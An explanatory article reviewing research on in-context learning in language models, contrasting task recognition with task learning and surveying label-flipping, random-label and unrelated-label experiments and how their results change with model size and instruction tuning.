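# Task recognition and task learning in in-context learning, and how they change with model size

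## What the two terms mean, and how changed labels tell them apart

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next, and the prompt is the text it has to continue. Here is a short prompt for sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable:

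> Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: The cast is superb. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Dull from start to finish. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I loved every minute. Sentiment:

A capable model continues with "positive". Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, made of an input and its label. The input–label mapping is the rule that pairs inputs with labels across the demonstrations.

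The model could have used the demonstrations in two ways. In task recognition, it uses them only to identify the task, here naming a review's sentiment, which it could already do after pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. In task learning, it works out from the four pairs which reviews go with which word, then applies that rule to the fifth review. Both give the same answer when the labels are correct, so experimenters change the labels to tell them apart.

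### Where the distinction came from

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In a footnote, they left open whether the term meant learning a task from scratch or recognising a pattern from training, and later in the paper they described a spectrum between the two. They thought the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas a model probably learns to unscramble words when prompted.

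Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the recognition end of that spectrum mathematically. In their example the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account the model has met many short biographies in which a nationality follows a name, and the demonstrations are evidence that the present text follows the same pattern. They call such a pattern a concept. The prediction is an average over the concepts the model knows, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

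p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The average is written as an integral to allow for a continuous range of concepts. Each demonstration shifts the weights on the concepts. If every demonstration is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, ten of them favour the right one by about a thousand to one, and the average nearly equals that concept's prediction.

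Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes that the right concept is among those behind the pretraining data. To see what happens when it isn't, they trained small models on an artificial corpus generated from five concepts. Accuracy on those five rose with the number of demonstrations, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five new concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same Bayesian view to full-sized language models. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the pairing of inputs with labels is evidence about the concept, and so are the inputs themselves.

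In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of inputs and labels matters by replacing the label of every demonstration with one drawn at random from the task's own label words. They used 26 datasets and six language models, each with two methods of getting an answer, and usually 16 demonstrations. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 when the model predicted the label from the input in the ordinary way. The demonstrations therefore helped mostly by showing the kind of text, the available answers and the format.

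Individual results varied around those averages. One six-billion-parameter model lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset when the demonstrations had random labels. Min and colleagues also tested their two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. They wrote that their models did not learn new tasks at test time if learning means capturing the input–label correspondence in the demonstrations, but did if it includes adapting to the inputs, answers and format shown there.

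Meanwhile other researchers were showing that a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, can fit a rule to examples in its prompt. In Garg, Tsipras and colleagues' *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) the prompt consists of numerical inputs and the outputs of a linear function, with new random coefficients each time, and the network has to predict the next output. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a model's error bit by bit. Writing c for the current guess at the coefficients, one step on an example (x, y) is

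c′ = c − 2α[(c·x − y)x + λc]

where α sets the size of the step and λ penalises large coefficients. The output y enters only alongside its own x, so shuffling the outputs would ruin the fit. Transformers that they trained on such problems gave nearly the same predictions as ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, argued for the same mechanism, also from simple regression tasks. None of this is direct evidence about language models, which train on text and not on thousands of regression problems. It does establish that the architecture allows learning from pairs.

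### Definitions, and one prompt with four sets of labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both things happen, and defined them so that an experiment could separate them. In task recognition the model identifies the task from the inputs and the labels without using the information about which label belongs to which input, and then answers from its prior, meaning what pretraining alone would lead it to answer. For a test input x and demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model that only recognises satisfies

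p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The left side has the pairs. The right side has a heap of inputs and a separate heap of labels, and the equation holds if the model's probabilities are the same either way. Task learning is the ability to take a new input–label mapping from the demonstrations, for which the pairs are indispensable. (Some work on the internals of models uses the terms more narrowly: in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) recognition is roughly finding the set of possible labels, and learning is choosing the right one among them.)

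Jerry Wei and colleagues made much the same distinction in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), and both teams concluded that small models mostly recognise tasks, while large ones also learn them. Between them, the teams used four kinds of label. The table applies each kind to the prompt above and shows how an idealised task-recognising model and an idealised task-learning model would label "I loved every minute."

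| | Gold | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| Pure recogniser answers | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
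| Pure learner answers | positive | a guess | negative | bar |
| Counted as correct | positive | positive | positive | bar |

Gold labels, which are the correct ones, cannot separate a model that only recognises the task from one that only learns it from the examples. With random labels, the recogniser performs as before because the labels still include "positive" and "negative", while the learner has no consistent rule to learn and can only guess. Scoring uses the true labels.

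Pan and colleagues treat accuracy with random labels as a measure of task recognition alone. That is right for a model that ignores the pairs, but a model that both recognises the task and learns from the pairs will lose accuracy when the labels are random. Suppose a model would be right 90% of the time from its prior on a task with two labels, but the random pairs determine half its answers, which are then right only 50% of the time. It scores 70%, though its ability to recognise the task is unchanged. A low score with random labels can therefore be a sign of task learning.

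A model that only recognises tasks can't tell which unrelated label to give, because "foo" and "bar" don't indicate which class each stands for unless they are paired with inputs. The experimenter has to score answers against the renamed labels, so that "bar" is correct for a favourable review. Wei and colleagues used foo and bar with a plain "Input/Output" template by default. Pan and colleagues used digits, letters or punctuation marks. They found that even these carry some meaning from pretraining ("0" leans towards negative), so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt. They also removed task words such as "sentiment" from the template, but kept them in the gold and random prompts. The difference between their gold and unrelated scores therefore reflects changes to both the template and the labels.

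Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict the model's prior. Researchers call it override when the model follows the demonstrated mapping despite this conflict. Wei and colleagues left the test labels unchanged, so a model that follows the demonstrations is marked wrong, and low accuracy indicates override. In an appendix they flip the test labels too, which makes high accuracy the sign of override. An accuracy of 20% on flipped labels therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether the test labels were also flipped.

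With two classes and scoring against the true labels, the arithmetic is simple. Let a be the accuracy the model gets from its prior, and w the share of its answers that follow the flipped mapping. The remaining 1 − w are right with probability a. Those that follow the mapping are the prior's answers turned round, so they are right with probability 1 − a. This gives

accuracy = (1 − w)a + w(1 − a)

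For a = 0.9, the accuracy is 90% when w = 0, 50% when w = 0.5 and 10% when w = 1. Conversely, an accuracy of 30% would imply w = 0.75.

Accuracies near 50% are hard to interpret. A model that guesses at random scores 50%, but so does one that guesses half the time and divides its other answers evenly between prior and mapping. Adding a share g of guesses to the formula shows that accuracy drops below 50% exactly when more answers follow the flipped mapping than follow the prior. Wei and colleagues read anything above 50% as inability to override. By that standard, a model that follows the flipped labels in 40% of its answers and its prior in the other 60% would count as unable to override, because it scores 58%. Accuracy below 50% is good evidence that override is common, but accuracy at or just above 50% could come from a model that divides its answers between prior and mapping or from one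 that is guessing.

### Renaming a task, reversing it, and learning a new rule

The pure learner in the table still relies on pretraining for its ability to classify sentiment. To answer "bar", it has to group "I loved every minute" with "The cast is superb" and not with "Dull from start to finish", and four demonstrations could hardly teach it that. The demonstrations supply only the mapping from symbols to classes, which is one bit of information when there are two classes. The six-way question-classification dataset that both teams used allows 720 ways to assign six symbols to six classes, or just under ten bits. This is still task learning by Pan and colleagues' definition, because a model that ignored the demonstrated pairs could not find the mapping.

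In one check, Wei and colleagues kept the labels foo and bar but also replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even their largest models did no better than guessing on almost all the datasets. This suggests that much of the models' success with an ordinary foo/bar prompt comes from already knowing what the words in the inputs mean. The result doesn't measure the limits of learning, because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, a person would struggle with the task too.

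Pan and colleagues concede in their limitations section that a model that succeeds with abstract labels may be running something like gradient descent over the demonstrations, or may be mapping patterns in them to concepts from pretraining. They write that either mechanism might to some extent count as "an advanced form of" task recognition.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that concession in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* They trained small transformers to compute a linear function of the input, then output an arbitrary symbol that stood for the result. The model could find the symbol by looking up a demonstration with the same result. This imitates judging a review's sentiment and then looking up whether such reviews get "foo" or "bar". After training on a wide enough range of symbols, the model could handle symbols it had not seen in training.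 When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, it failed, even though the symbols it needed were in the prompt.

Reversing the labels conveys the same single bit of information as renaming them, but the usual meanings of the label words now conflict with the demonstrated mapping. A score well below 50% therefore shows that the demonstrated mapping outweighed the prior, which foo/bar labels cannot show. It does not show that the model learned a new way of sorting reviews, since the model could sort them as before and swap the outputs. On Xie and colleagues' theory, the model might even do this by recognition. If the pretraining text includes games of opposites, "sentiment, reversed" could be another known concept, and the pairs with reversed labels would be evidence for it. Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition excludes this case because the model uses the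 pairs.

The remaining case is a rule that pretraining did not supply. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this with lists of random whole numbers, labelled by whether a weighted sum exceeded a threshold. The weights were random and there were no word meanings to help, and their best model beat guessing by 19 points on lists of sixteen numbers. Here the demonstrations have to convey much more than a code. Even so, one could argue that this kind of rule is familiar from pretraining and only the weights are new.

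The same reply can be made to the regression experiments. When a transformer trained on many linear functions fits a new one, it finds coefficients that weren't in its training data, but the function still belongs to the family it was trained on. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, the predictions of larger and deeper networks converged on those of Bayesian estimators. For such networks, "running a learning algorithm" and "inferring which known concept applies" may describe the same computation.

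Wang and colleagues tested a stranger rule on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters. They assigned each word one of ten label words by applying a random linear map to the model's internal vector for that word. The model scored about 10%, which is chance. It did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs and it only had to look up the answer. A small transformer trained specifically on the first task could do it, so the task was possible. But the rule corresponds to nothing a reader could notice about the words, so the model's failure is weak evidence about rules that a person might want to teach. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can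 learn "truly novel tasks", though they struggle to overcome preferences from pretraining.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "learning". A model that succeeds with foo and bar as labels must be using the pairing of inputs and labels, which meets Min and colleagues' strict definition. This is useful in itself, because users can invent a labelling code and have the model follow it. But it doesn't show that a model can learn a distinction it does not already draw. Testing that requires a rule that was absent from pretraining, and this absence is hard to verify for a large model. Xie and colleagues could test unseen concepts only because they had generated the whole pretraining corpus.

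## The 2023 experiments that linked task learning to model size

In 2023, two teams separately tested these label changes on families of models, which ranged across the two studies from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested whether models would follow flipped labels and learn unrelated ones. Pan and colleagues, at Princeton, compared gold, random and unrelated labels.

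### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues used seven datasets. Two cover sentiment, in film reviews (SST-2) and financial texts. The others cover hate speech (ETHOS), subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ), question types (TREC), duplicate questions (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). They used 100 test items per dataset, normally with 16 demonstrations per class in each prompt, and drew new demonstrations for each item. A score near 50% on 100 items has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences on a single dataset could easily be due to chance.

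The experiments covered five families of models. GPT-3 consists of OpenAI's plain pretrained models, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models further to follow instructions, and the Codex models further on program code. PaLM consists of three Google models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM is the same three models after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

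For the flipping test, the team reversed a growing share of the demonstrations' labels, from none to all, and scored answers against the true labels. They left out TREC because it has six classes. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If its prior alone would have scored 90.3%, the formula for w implies that about 84% of its answers followed the flipped mapping. Wei and Zhou's blog post gives the same drop for code-davinci-002, a Codex model, so one of the two names is probably wrong. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. By the same formula, at least 69% of its answers followed the flipped labels, and more if its prior makes mistakes. Both estimates assume that the model always answered with one of the two labels. Wei and colleagues note that models, especially small ones, sometimes gave some other answer, which lowers accuracy even if the model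 hasn't overridden its prior.

Small models' accuracy stayed fairly level, often above 50%, even when every label was flipped. Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding prior knowledge is an emergent ability, one that appears only in large models. They thought this notable because larger models presumably have stronger priors to overcome. Kossen and colleagues later disputed how complete the override is.

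Results on individual datasets did not always match the averages. On SUBJ, accuracy fell in every model, including the smallest, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps models associate the words "subjective" and "objective" only loosely with kinds of sentence, and so have a weaker prior to override.

A flat curve near 50% may also come from a model that can't do the task. Even with correct labels, Davinci did no better than guessing on QQP and RTE, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why the GPT-3 family mostly didn't show the trend. Inability to do the tasks may also explain some of the small models' apparent failure to override their priors.

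### Unrelated labels and lists of numbers

When Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with foo and bar, large models lost very little accuracy and small models lost much more. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations. The model size needed to beat guessing depended on the task. On RTE, with eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B did about as well as guessing, and PaLM-540B did much better. On ETHOS, PaLM's accuracy jumped at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. The two weaker Codex models did no better than guessing on either task, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80% on both. On SST-2, TREC, SUBJ and financial sentiment, even small models could beat guessing with few demonstrations.

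So task learning did not begin at one particular size. Each PaLM model is also about eight times the size of the one below it, and what looks like a jump in accuracy might be a gradual rise between those sizes.

A model can learn to label one dataset's reviews "foo" or "bar" without learning a general rule that favourable reviews are "bar". This happened with text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model, which labelled 80% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Its accuracy was only 54% when the demonstrations came from SST-2 and the test items from Rotten Tomatoes, another sentiment dataset, and 44% with the datasets swapped. The larger text-curie-001 went from 94% to 90% in both cases.

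To compare flipped labels with unrelated ones, Wei and colleagues flipped the test labels as well as those in the demonstrations, so that a high score meant following the demonstrations. Models almost always did better with unrelated labels, as one would expect, since the demonstrations then don't contradict the labels' usual meanings. The gap was widest for medium-sized models. On SST-2, text-curie-001 scored 74 points lower with flipped labels than with "foo" and "bar". It could learn a mapping from demonstrations, but it kept to the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" when those were the labels. Failing to follow flipped labels is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn a mapping from demonstrations.

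On lists of sixteen random numbers labelled by a weighted sum, code-davinci-002 beat guessing by 19 points. The smaller Codex models beat guessing by at most 9 points, which is less than two standard errors. Even with 64 numbers, code-davinci-002 could still do the task. In PaLM, however, size made almost no difference. All three PaLM models could handle lists of eight numbers, the longest that Wei and colleagues tried with them, and PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B. The team inferred that some factor other than size, which they could not identify, set code-davinci-002 apart.

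The task may also require less learning than it seems to. The published procedure appears to draw the hidden weights, like the numbers in the lists, from 1 to 1,000. If so, every weight is positive, and a model could do well by judging whether the numbers in a list are large overall. By a rough calculation, that shortcut agrees with the true rule about five times in six when the threshold is near the middle of the range. A model could therefore beat guessing by 19 points without working out sixteen separate weights.

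### Random and unrelated labels in Pan and colleagues' experiments

Pan and colleagues used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and language inference (entailment and paraphrase detection). They tested the four GPT-3 models and two openly available families, OPT (350 million to 66 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). They chose versions without instruction tuning. Prompts contained 8 to 32 demonstrations and were written in three wordings.

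With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With just eight demonstrations, even the smallest models did better than chance, ada by about 10 points and OPT-350M by about 5. With unrelated labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models gained little from extra demonstrations and mostly did worse than they had with random labels. The largest models, given 32 demonstrations, did much better than with random labels. Davinci and OPT-66B needed only 16 to match their accuracy with gold labels. LLaMA-65B also improved with more demonstrations but did not reach its accuracy with gold labels.

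Pan and colleagues concluded that models of every size can recognise tasks, and that task learning grows with scale while recognition does not grow much. The results support the claim about task learning better than the claim about recognition. Scores with random labels could stay flat even if recognition improved, provided larger models also relied more on the randomly labelled pairs. In a task with two classes, answers based on those pairs would be right about half the time. A small model whose prior is right 70% of the time would then score 68% if the pairs determined 10% of its answers. A large model whose prior is right 80% of the time would also score 68% if the pairs determined 40% of its answers.

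The accuracy gap between gold and random labels fits the claim about task learning. It was negligible for small models with eight demonstrations and widened as models grew, because accuracy rose with gold labels but not with random ones. Pan and colleagues use this to explain why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels, since most of the earlier experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, with 16 demonstrations.

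Accuracy with unrelated labels rose more steeply on sentiment than on language inference, where the curve was fairly flat. Pan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on their priors and on the wording of the prompt when a task is hard. But a model also has to tell whether one sentence follows from another before it can work out which digit stands for "yes". Accuracy with unrelated labels therefore depends on skill at the underlying task as well as on learning the mapping, and both may improve with size. Comparing each model's score with unrelated labels to its score with gold labels helps to separate the two, although a model that does badly with gold labels can match that score without having learned much.

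Digits and letters worked better as labels than punctuation marks, possibly because they are more common in pretraining text, though accuracy rose with model size for all three. OPT's results varied a lot between prompts, and Pan and colleagues suspected that its developers had not trained it for long enough.

### What counted as a large model

Davinci has 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues classed it as a small model. Flipping every label lowered its accuracy only to about chance, as it did for the rest of the GPT-3 family. Classifying models this way makes the conclusion partly circular. If Davinci counts as small because it doesn't override its prior, it can't be evidence against the claim that large models override theirs.

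In Pan and colleagues' results, davinci is one of the best examples of task learning. Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish task learning from override, which means following flipped labels despite their usual meanings. Pan and colleagues never flipped the labels, and a model can learn what a digit stands for but still fail to label a good review "negative".

That leaves one real discrepancy, because Wei and colleagues found davinci weak with unrelated labels as well. On many tasks it lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model when foo and bar replaced the natural labels. Part of this may be due to a higher starting accuracy. With two classes, a model that scores 55% on natural labels can lose only 5 points before it is guessing, whereas one that scores 85% can lose 35. The most capable model in a family can therefore have the largest drop and still the highest score.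 The teams also used different datasets, templates and symbols, any of which might matter. Wei and colleagues normally gave davinci at least as many demonstrations as Pan and colleagues did, so a shortage of demonstrations is not the reason. Neither team ran the other's prompts, so the rest of the difference remains unexplained.

Comparisons across OpenAI's model families have a further weakness because OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. Wei and colleagues assumed that size increased along each series. Even the sizes usually given for ada, babbage and curie are inferences, which EleutherAI, a research group, made by matching the models' benchmark scores to those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size.

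The models' training also differed. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI released code-davinci-002 in 2022 for generating code, then made text-davinci-002 from it by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. So davinci, which did not override its prior, and text-davinci-002, which overrode it in most of its answers, were trained differently and may not differ in size at all.

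The three PaLM models give the cleanest comparison in Wei and colleagues' work, because they share their training data and procedure and differ only in size. Their results with flipped labels and their jumps on RTE and ETHOS are good evidence that size itself matters, though their results on lists of numbers suggest that size isn't enough for every kind of learning. Pan and colleagues also found that performance with unrelated labels rises with size within three families of pretrained models, a result that does not depend on comparing davinci with its retrained successors.

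### Changing the balance by further training

Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM at the same size shows the effect of instruction tuning. With foo and bar as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and almost matched PaLM-62B. The effect varied widely across datasets, with instruction tuning raising the 8B model's accuracy by 28 points on SST-2 and lowering it by 23 on SUBJ. With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was answering with words other than foo and bar.

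Flipped labels had the opposite result. No Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below guessing level even when every label was flipped, whereas plain PaLM's fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the learning of mappings but strengthens reliance on the prior even more. This makes sense if the tuning tasks use ordinary label words, since the model is then trained to answer by what those words mean. But fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002 had also been fine-tuned and was the team's clearest case of a model overriding its prior.

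Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tried to restore the lost ability by training Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 classification datasets. The prompts had no instructions, and every label was replaced by one of about 30,000 arbitrary numbers, letter strings or words, so the model could get them right only by using the demonstrated pairs. They then tested the model on 11 other datasets, with four demonstrations per class. For the flipping test, they used only datasets with two labels and flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test examples, so a higher score means more answers that follow the demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after symbol tuning. The results for unrelated and natural labels are from prompts without instructions.

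| Model | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels | Natural labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 26.5 → 53.0 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 61.6 → 54.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 23.8 → 57.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 20.7 → 54.7 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The flipped-label scores at least doubled, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. The same amount of extra instruction tuning left them almost unchanged, so the gain came from the arbitrary symbols. Still, the averages after symbol tuning were only a little above guessing, and the tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on only some datasets. The 8B model also lost about 7 points with natural labels, so its flipped-label score may have moved towards 50% partly because its prior weakened.

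Before symbol tuning, the largest model has the lowest flipped-label score, but this doesn't show that it relied on its prior the most. A model that ignores the demonstrations is right in this test only when its prior is wrong, so a better prior is enough to lower the score.

With unrelated labels, the symbol-tuned 8B model did better than the original 62B model, and the symbol-tuned 62B model did better than the original 540B one. A few thousand steps of training improved task learning as much as an eightfold increase in size. Tuning the 8B model took about an hour on 64 of Google's chips. After tuning, accuracy with unrelated labels still rose with size from 8B to 540B, but size alone no longer indicated how well a model could learn a task.

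Training on the reversed task itself is a more direct remedy. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a test in which a model must answer "No" when a series of steps leads back to the starting point and "Yes" when it doesn't. Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting with demonstrations, which worked badly, and it worked especially well when the training examples included demonstrations. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights to suit the new mapping, so the model's success is no longer purely in-context learning.

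Later studies found that instruction tuning has a similar effect when a prompt contradicts what a model knows about the world. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), pretrained models mostly went along with contradictory statements at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, instruction tuning reduced the accuracy loss caused by context by 40% to 70%.

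*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models from three families rejected a false statement on its own much more often than their pretrained versions did, but the difference nearly vanished when the statement came in a coherent passage. A list of reversed labels with no explanation is more like the statement on its own. If the result carries over to labels, instruction-tuned models might follow reversed labels more readily when the prompt gives some reason for the reversal.

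## Evidence against a clean divide between small and large models

Wei et al. and Pan et al. based their conclusions on accuracy at a few prompt lengths. Kossen et al. recorded the probability that models gave to each label, for every number of demonstrations from zero to the most the prompt could hold. A language model predicts each word of its prompt from the words before it, so a single run on a prompt with 140 demonstrations also gives its predictions for every smaller number. Kossen et al. tested three openly available model families, LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine classification tasks.

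### Random labels harm small models too

The table shows how much LLaMA-2's log-likelihood and accuracy fell when random labels replaced gold ones in the longest prompts (140 demonstrations for SST-2, 79 for SUBJ and 28 for RTE). Log-likelihood is the log probability the model gives the correct label, averaged over the test items. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Model | SST-2, log-likelihood | SST-2, accuracy | SUBJ, accuracy | RTE, log-likelihood | RTE, accuracy |
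|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 19.8 | 46.0 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 34.8 | 29.8 | 0.22 | 14.0 |

In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.42 means that the probability of the correct label typically fell by about a third, and a loss of 0.51 means that it fell by 40%. On SST-2, the 7B model was nearly as sensitive to the labels as the 70B model, and on SUBJ it lost more accuracy. The RTE result looks more like a divide, because the probability fell by 3% at 7B and 20% at 70B, but Kossen and colleagues note that the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on RTE even with gold labels, so their performance could not fall much.

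Model family mattered as well as size. Falcon-40B lost more than Falcon-7B on SST-2 (0.34 versus 0.20), but LLaMA-2 7B lost more than either Falcon model.

Accuracy can hide this kind of harm because it depends only on which label is most probable. If the probability of "positive" drops from 95% to 60%, the answer is still "positive". Kossen and colleagues found that randomising just a fifth of the SST-2 labels was enough to lower the log-likelihood of LLaMA-2 70B, while its accuracy held fairly steady until about 60% of the labels were random.

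The harm from random labels also grows with the number of demonstrations. Pan and colleagues found a negligible gap between gold and random labels for small models with eight demonstrations. That may well be right for eight, but LLaMA-2 7B lost 28 points with 140.

Random labels can help and harm a model at the same time. In the small Falcon models, log-likelihood sometimes rose with the number of randomly labelled demonstrations, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to task recognition. But it stayed well below its level with gold labels. Pan and colleagues' flat accuracy curves could come from the same two effects cancelling out.

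Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a mapping they could not know from pretraining, by having them identify which of two members of the research team wrote each private message. The team used 109 of 151 messages from a workplace chat, after removing links, meeting notes and the like. Larger LLaMA-2 models did better, but every model in the study except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat guessing, including the other 7B models. Some messages contain names that could help identify the writer. Still, accuracy was much the same when the letters A and B replaced the writers' names as labels, and a model can't tell which writer is "A" without using the message-label pairs in the prompt.

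Accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities may seem to emerge at a certain size because of the choice of metric, as Liu (2026) notes in *In-Context Fixation*. Suppose four models of increasing size give the flipped label a probability of 40%, 48%, 52% and 60%. If those figures held for every test item, the share of answers following the flipped labels would jump from 0% to 100% between the second model and the third. Real test items vary, which softens the jump, but the change can still look much sharper than it is. Wei and colleagues' claim that override emerges with size rests on accuracy, so the objection applies to it.

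Flipped labels affect even smaller models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, two were state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2), and two were hybrids of these designs (Zamba2 and Hymba). State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier word. When they flipped the labels of both the demonstrations and the test items, every model scored higher with demonstrations than without. This included Mamba2 and Zamba2, which had gained almost nothing from demonstrations with gold labels on the same tasks.

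This shows that models of about a billion parameters respond to flipped labels, but not that they adopt the flipped mapping. Without demonstrations, a model follows its prior, so it scores badly on flipped test items. For example, its accuracy could rise from 20% to 45% only because the demonstrations made its answers more random. The low starting point may also explain why Mamba2 and Zamba2 gained more here than with gold labels.

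### Prompts in which every label is the same

Liu tested six pretrained models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, on prompts whose eight demonstrations all had the same label. In the main task, the model had to decide whether a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. When every demonstration had the label "cat", no model classified more than 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. When the two labels were equally common in the prompt, the models scored between 51% and 86%.

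So small models clearly don't ignore labels, but this experiment cannot show whether they use the pairing of labels with inputs. If every label is "cat", shuffling the labels leaves the prompt unchanged, so Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition holds whatever the model does. The model might be copying the word that follows each input, or it might have inferred that the task is to answer "cat" every time. Liu accepts that, under Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory, eight identical labels are strong evidence for such a constant task.

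Liu labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb) that followed no rule. The four models tested put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that the models treat the labels in the prompt as the only permitted answers, and that a Bayesian learner would not, because the nonsense labels fit no coherent concept.

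That second step seems wrong to me as an inference about Bayesian learners in general, because a learner pretrained on many lists of examples could reasonably expect the next answer to come from the same set as the previous ones, however odd the set.

One of Liu's own results also counts against the idea of a closed list. In a version with four animals, the demonstrations had only the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish", but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B labelled about 45% of the dogs correctly, compared with 1% for Pythia-1B. Llama and Qwen had apparently recognised that the task was to name animals.

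The effect of order fits copying better. A single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. Kossen and colleagues found a milder effect, in which models given equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations favoured whichever mapping came last. A model that allowed for the rule changing partway through would also favour later demonstrations, so order alone doesn't prove copying. Models also don't copy automatically. When Kossen and colleagues included the test item itself among ten demonstrations, with a flipped label, the models did not reliably repeat that label until the item appeared four times.

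### How fully large models override their priors

Kossen and colleagues also flipped every label and scored answers by the flipped mapping. On SST-2, LLaMA-2 scored 34 points lower than with ordinary labels at 7B, 14 points lower at 13B and 2 points lower at 70B. If a model sorts reviews with accuracy a under either mapping, and a share w of its answers follow the flipped one, then

gap = (1 − w)(2a − 1)

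With a = 0.95, the three gaps imply that about 62%, 84% and 98% of answers followed the flipped labels. Model size has a large effect here, as Wei and colleagues said, but even the 7B model overrode its prior more than half the time.

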